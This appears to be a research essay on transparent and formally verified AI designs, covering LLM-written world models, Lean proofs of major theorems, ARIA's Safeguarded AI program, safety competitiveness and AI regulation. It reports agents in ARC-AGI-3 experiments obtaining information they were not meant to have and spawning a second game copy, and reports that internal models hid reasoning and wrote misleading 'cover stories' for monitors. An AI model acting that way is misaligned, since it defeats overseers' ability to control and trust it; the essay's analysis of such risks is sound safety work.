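The checked program always scored higher, but with the strongest setting it gained only 2.3 points while using more than three times as many tokens (weighted by price). Each agent played each game once, so a gap that small could be due to chance. A third version, which had to write a program but not simplify or check it, did worse than text notes in three of the four settings. In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with text notes completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than people used.

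A strong agent may therefore not need a readable program to play well. People can read the text notes too, but the agent may not act on them. Anyone who wants a transparent model they can run and test has to use the extra tokens.

### Probability models and altered physics

Language models can also write probabilistic programs. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) presents a system that writes a new program for each situation someone describes in words. For a story about a tug-of-war, the program might include variables for each player's strength and tiredness. This could help with the problem that held Bayesian networks back, since people would no longer have to name every variable in advance. However, the work is a proof of concept, and it aims to explain how people reason, so a program could imitate human judgment and still be wrong about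 the world.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, 2026) is a stricter test, set in 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from ours, so that a model can't just recite a textbook. An AI agent chooses experiments, sees how the particles move, and then submits an explanation in words and a Python program for the law. Of the 11 models tested, the strongest passed only half of the worlds. The models consistently failed when they had to infer something hidden that nobody had mentioned, such as invisible particles that act like dark matter.

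These results date from May 2026, and models have improved since. By July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a clear lead on the benchmark's public leaderboard, according to amorehead's *A bittersweet lesson in the learning* (2026). The grading also has a weakness. The simulator can check the Python program, but *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which uses the benchmark, explains that another language model, also opaque, scores the written explanation of the law, with a pass mark of 0.90.

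A newer benchmark, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), has 15 basic scenes. Fourteen of them each change one physical law, and the other uses ordinary physics, which could show whether a model reports changed laws when none have changed.

### Two very large proofs

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence, because a proof checker needs no data from the world. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Its kernel, the part that does the checking, is small compared with the proofs.

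In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and they succeeded once they shared a map of which theorems depended on which.

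Two months later, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Human proof | 129 pages, plus earlier results | About 15,000 pages in over 500 articles |
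| Time the agents took | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Errors found | Several false statements by the agents | Many minor errors in published work, and 34 noteworthy deviations from it |

People wrote none of the mathematics for Fermat's theorem except the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes commented on priorities. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the team rebuilt the whole proof from source and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and an independently written version of Lean's kernel also accepted it.

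The classification project found a more serious error in human-written mathematics. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a key claim in Walter's 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem was false, with the group PSL₂(49) as a counterexample. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the gap. The classification still holds, but mathematicians had relied on a faulty argument for 40 years.

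Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says Claude's proof reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about formalization. His point about formalization is the relevant one here.

People who rely on a checked proof still have to know what they are trusting. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. By definition, a function for cutting up text should have returned nothing in a certain case, but the compiled version returned the whole text. These two results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The false proof worked only because it used an option that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the kernel was not at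 fault. Listing the proof's axioms reveals that it depends on the compiler.

### How ARIA's program changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a version of this scheme, called Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Dalrymple's original 2024 plan was to build software for writing world models, specifications and proofs, train specialized AI to use that software, and apply both to physical systems such as power grids. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, a system that verifies the AI's outputs before anyone acts on them.

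In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine learning part shortly before applications for its second phase closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that every frontier model of the past year exceeded his expectations. He now expects ordinary models to gain many of the needed abilities soon, and says he would probably have funded none of the applicants.

ARIA then dropped a planned call for work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the program's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA originally aimed to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than general chat access. This aim depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk models openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had ruled this out.

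In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. It moves the £18 million originally meant for machine learning into tools that help AI agents produce verified code, designs and models. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so the program aims instead to make society more resilient. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

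The security work has a precedent in an earlier DARPA program, where verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. But the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI will change that.

ARIA's first decision was a forecast that opaque models would learn to write formal proofs without specialized training. The two large proofs of 2026 support this forecast for mathematics. ARIA's other decisions concern how companies release AI and what governments will agree to, so they are not evidence that the gatekeeper design fails technically.

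### When the specification leaves something out

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a program can pass every test and still fail in play. In the small board game it studied, a tie-break rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule could pass all its tests on random games and correctly predict at least 98% of the states its planner visited. Yet a planner using that program scored only 40% against one using the real rules, compared with the roughly 50% expected between equal players.

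The expected harm follows a simple formula:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

Play cost is the loss from missing the rule, here 0.091 points per game. Rarity is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. A test of five random games would miss this rule 88% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.080 points per game. A test of a hundred would miss it 8% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.007.

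The language model could turn a stated rule into code, but it never inferred the missing rule, even when given more examples. Testing on skilled play worked better. In a second game, a faulty program passed 8,156 checks and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. But that planner already knew the real rules, and nobody has such a planner for a hospital or an economy.

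### When nobody can read the result

Claude assessed its Fermat proof as "not readable as mathematics". The published version has no comments, and about two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat one from another file. It averages about 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's paper, though many of those lines prove results that Wiles could cite. A blogger at Computational Complexity (2026) suspects that formal proofs in theoretical computer science would also be far longer than the human ones.

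The usual reply is that people need to read only the statement, not the proof. That works well for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is longer, because it must define 26 sporadic groups and several infinite families. A specification for a power grid would be longer still, and reviewers would have no standard textbook version to compare it with. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions.

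Machine-written work also needs maintenance, as XCON's rules did. One upgrade of Lean and its main library changed 26% of the Fermat proof's files, and 19% needed individual repairs. AI can probably do most of these repairs, and for a proof, the checker will show whether they worked.

### When no short program exists

Nobody has found a short, readable program for recognizing faces, and a language model may not find one either. One option is to make only part of the system readable. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the rules of a virtual world in code, and a learned video model turns the current state into images. People can inspect what happens in that world without knowing how the video model draws it. This would not help with a task such as reading an x-ray, where the hard part is understanding the image.

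Ammann's thesis suggests another reply, which is to leave the network opaque and prove something about its behavior. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy until it comes to rest at the bottom. If AI can find a similar quantity for a power grid, and a checker can prove that this quantity always decreases while the network controls the grid, the grid will settle down. People don't have to know how the network chooses its actions, but they still need an accurate model of the grid.

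### When the author cheats or makes mistakes

An opaque model that writes a transparent one might have aims of its own, or might game the test because that is easier than doing the task. Rodionov reports that in early versions of the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, one agent obtained information it was not supposed to have. Another apparently started a second copy of a game to use as a simulator. Rodionov then isolated the agents from the internet and blocked second copies.

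Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the program has to be correct in every case. Independent checkers make cheating harder still. Honest mistakes in a proof also matter less. Claude's agents wrote some false intermediate statements, but these could not have made the final theorem false, because the kernel would have rejected any proof of them.

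This protection doesn't extend to a specification or world model that AI helped to write. A proof checker can't verify whether an assumption about electricity demand is true, or whether the author left out something inconvenient. Ammann concedes in the thesis that how much people gain from AI here still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

### A test outside mathematics and software

Drug supply would be a good place to test the scheme, because failures are easy to count. An ARIA-funded team has already interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modeled how the chains operate. In a fuller test, a language model would write a readable model of the chain and a program for placing orders. The specification might require that no more than one hospital in 1,000 runs out of an essential drug in any month.

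Researchers should compare this with current practice and with the same language model placing orders directly. They should also remove a few important facts from the specification, such as that a vaccine spoils when a truck's refrigerator fails, and see whether reviewers notice without being told.

One factory closure can cause shortages at hundreds of hospitals, so the trial would have to last through several major disruptions. If shortages were independent, 3,000 hospital-months without one would be enough to support the promised rate at 95% confidence. The scheme would pass if it kept shortages within the promised rate through those disruptions, matched the cost of the directly placed orders, and took reviewers no more time than they now spend on planning. If most failures instead came from facts that nobody had thought to include, language models would have saved people the work of writing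 knowledge down, but knowing what to write would still be difficult.

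## Whether a safety design has to win on performance

Stockfish's developers dropped their readable formula because a neural network won more games, and they had no reason to keep the weaker method. A safety design may not have to perform best to be used. Governments can restrict what developers sell, a readable system might only have to check a stronger one, and developers may accept worse performance if they stop trusting their own models.

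### Christiano's case for competitiveness

Paul Christiano argued in a 2017 essay, *Directions and desiderata for AI control*, that a safe design has to be competitive, working about as well as the unsafe alternative and costing about as much. The key sentence, quoted in a 2019 forum discussion, *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, begins "You can't unilaterally use uncompetitive alignment techniques". If the safe design costs much more, the most capable systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk. One country could regulate its own developers, but a less careful country might then overtake it. Christiano thinks societies will pay something extra for safety, but that a higher cost requires more coordination.

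The person who started the discussion compared a safer AI design to a far safer car, which saves few lives if hardly anyone buys it.

Similarly, in early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two fell out over limits on military use, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

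*Three Kinds of Competitiveness* divides competitiveness into how well a system performs, what it costs to build and run, and how soon it is available. OpenAI's weight-sparse models cost too much to be competitive. The main problem with guaranteed safe AI is that it isn't available yet, because for most tasks nobody has the audited world model it needs.

### A fixed cost and a growing one

Suppose two developers have equal budgets, and the compute each uses for training grows tenfold every year. One builds ordinary models, while the other builds only readable models, which at first need twice as much compute to reach the same ability. The table compares the results if that factor stays at two and if it doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

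| Tenfold increases so far | Fixed cost: compute factor | Fixed cost: months behind | Growing cost: compute factor | Growing cost: months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 22 |

If compute budgets grow tenfold every 12 months, a careful developer whose design needs k times as much compute as a rival's to reach the same performance will be 12 × log₁₀(k) months behind. A factor of 64 is about 1.8 tenfold increases, so the delay is about 22 months.

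Catching up is even harder if the compute overhead grows with scale. With a fixed overhead, the careful developer can always match the rival by using twice as much compute. With a growing overhead, the added compute raises the overhead further, so after five increases the careful developer would need about 380 times the rival's compute. If the rival's model cost $1 billion to train, matching it would cost $380 billion instead of $2 billion.

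A fixed compute overhead can also be too large. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones, which would put them two to three years behind on this timetable even if that multiple never rose.

Whether a developer can accept a four-month delay depends on its lead. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes an economic model in which safety tends to be higher when one developer is far ahead and lower when competitors are evenly matched. In the model, safety can be especially low when the leader is only slightly ahead, because the others may give up safety to catch up.

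### Laws that require an explanation

American lenders already work under a rule of this kind. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just tell applicants their score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B suggests one way to find the reasons for denying credit. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose those people averaged 40 points for payment history and 30 for the age of their accounts, while the applicant got 15 and 25. The applicant is 25 points short on payment history and only 5 short on account age, so payment history is the main reason.

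That calculation is easy with a scorecard. A neural network doesn't assign points to payment history, so the lender has to use post-hoc methods to estimate how much payment history affected the decision. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving accurate reasons. The Bureau also said that lenders must be able to validate any post-hoc approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

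The bureau has since become much less active, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, which circulars only interpret, so the bureau can't remove it by withdrawing guidance. In November 2025 the bureau proposed changes to Regulation B's provisions on discrimination, but it did not propose changing the notice requirement.

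The rule has influenced lenders' models without restricting them to scorecards. The online lender Upstart uses machine learning with more than a thousand variables and still sends the required notices. Equifax developed a neural network for credit scoring in which increasing any given input can move the score in only one direction, which makes the reasons for a decision easier to extract. In 2022, the research group FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested commercial explanation tools on credit models and found that some could reliably identify the important factors, although no tool was best at everything.

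Lenders have generally adopted machine learning faster for marketing and fraud detection, where the notice rule matters less, than for lending decisions. This suggests that the rule slows the spread of opaque models, but lending decisions also receive more scrutiny for other reasons. In FICO's competition the readable models were as accurate as the opaque ones, so lenders might have kept using scorecards without any law. Credit is therefore weak evidence that a legal requirement would keep transparent models in use if they performed worse than opaque ones.

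The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the businesses using them can interpret the output. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither rule requires the model itself to be readable. The design requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

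A 2025 judgment of the EU's highest court, under the older data protection law, comes closer. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract, and the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to score her, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A faithful post-hoc explanation could meet this standard, though one that merely sounded plausible might not.

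### What frontier AI laws require

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce their risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Developers must document a model's architecture, but they can choose any architecture.

A developer can also comply with the American state laws in New York, California and Illinois using an opaque model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that from January 2027, New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California already requires published frameworks and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

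In the Paris Call, signed on November 9, six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. ARIA had already concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was becoming less likely.

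These laws could still help transparent designs indirectly. If auditors in Illinois rejected a safety case because nobody could inspect the model, developers would have a reason to build models that people can inspect.

### How capable a transparent checker has to be

A readable system that only checks a stronger system's work could be much weaker than that system, as a proof checker is much weaker than the system that finds the proofs. How much weaker it could be depends on what it has to check.

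Some chess moves are easier to check than others. If an engine reports checkmate in three moves, anyone who knows the rules can confirm it, however strong the engine is. But if the engine gives up its queen for an advantage that appears 20 moves later, Stockfish's old formula might score the move as a blunder. Judging that move takes skill close to the engine's.

Outside mathematics, a checker has to predict the consequences of an action well enough to recognize harm, even when the stronger system has made the action look harmless. It also has to let most useful actions through. If agents propose 10,000 harmless actions a day and the checker blocks 1% of them, people will have 100 extra cases to review.

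Christiano illustrates the same problem with an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up much of what such an AI could do. A checker that rejects everything it can't understand might be safe, but its users would lose useful work that competitors without the checker would still get.

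Yoshua Bengio told *The Guardian* in 2025 that an AI used as a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. On that view, a transparent model would still have to match the capabilities of opaque general-purpose agents even if it were only used to monitor them.

LawZero claims that its Scientist AI need not cost more than an ordinary model. This is plausible for the main training run, because the Predictor is a neural network and can use the same chips and much of the same text. But LawZero rules out reinforcement learning from real-world outcomes, and reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in AI agents. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only answer questions will lose to systems that act, because acting systems can choose what to investigate and don't have to wait for a person.

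LawZero could reply that a developer can use the Predictor as a guardrail for an ordinary agent, though the developer would then pay for two systems. Nobody can measure the total cost until LawZero finishes the software that sorts its training data.

### Developers who distrust their own models

Christiano's argument assumes that less careful developers gain an advantage. They may gain little if they can't control what they build, and by late 2026 many people inside the leading companies seemed to fear that they couldn't.

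Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some sources say these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

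The sources are anonymous, and some fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. But outside reviewers have also found reasons for distrust. In August, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) arguing that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review.

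If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that safety won't last as their abilities grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Developers have sometimes accepted slower progress for the sake of safety. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, which also slows the growth of their models' abilities. But both companies did this after the same wave of incidents, so neither had to slow down alone.

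Other cases are less impressive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. By September 1, the company was saying that it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Meanwhile, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic was updating its models to address complaints about cost and excessive refusals, and both companies were preparing to go public.

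Anthropic also had no plan to release a stronger system called Model 2, but said it had never intended to. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports that staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. A company gives up less by keeping a model internal if its own staff still benefit from it.

Microsoft has drafted a code that forbids its models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that it is meant to guide models from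 2027. The code covers behavior, so an opaque model could comply with it.

Some evidence also suggests that companies are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that companies have often not deployed safeguards on models they use internally. Those safeguards should cost far less than a new architecture. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who resigned from Anthropic as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) points out that companies released stronger models soon after their leaders called for slower progress.

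Christiano now supports a measure that would require far more sacrifice from developers than most transparent designs do. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argued in November that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. This is consistent with his 2017 essay, which allowed for measures that involved large sacrifices if developers coordinated. But in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that the industry is not on track to make the risk of losing control acceptably low.

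So far, developers have mostly accepted delays and restrictions for the sake of safety, which they can impose immediately on the models they already have. Switching to transparent models is harder, because none comes close to the abilities of the opaque models they distrust. Distrust alone may therefore lead developers to test opaque models for longer, or to monitor them with other opaque models, rather than replace them.

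### What adoption would look like

The best evidence would be a developer that kept a readable design after customers had a clearly better opaque alternative. For example, a company might sell agents that manage power grids and require them to plan with a world model that engineers have audited. It would publish the design's drawbacks in advance, such as using three times the compute or completing 10% fewer tasks.

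If the company still used that design two model generations later, while rivals sold opaque agents for the same job, it would show that a safety design can last without winning on performance. If a law had required the design, the example would count only if regulators kept enforcing the law as the performance gap widened. A pilot project would not count, and neither would a design that turned out not to reduce performance.

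A company that gave up on a transparent design would still provide useful evidence. If developers of grid agents dropped the audited world model because it reduced performance by a known amount, researchers could estimate how much performance those developers would trade for transparency, and so how small the next design's loss would have to be.
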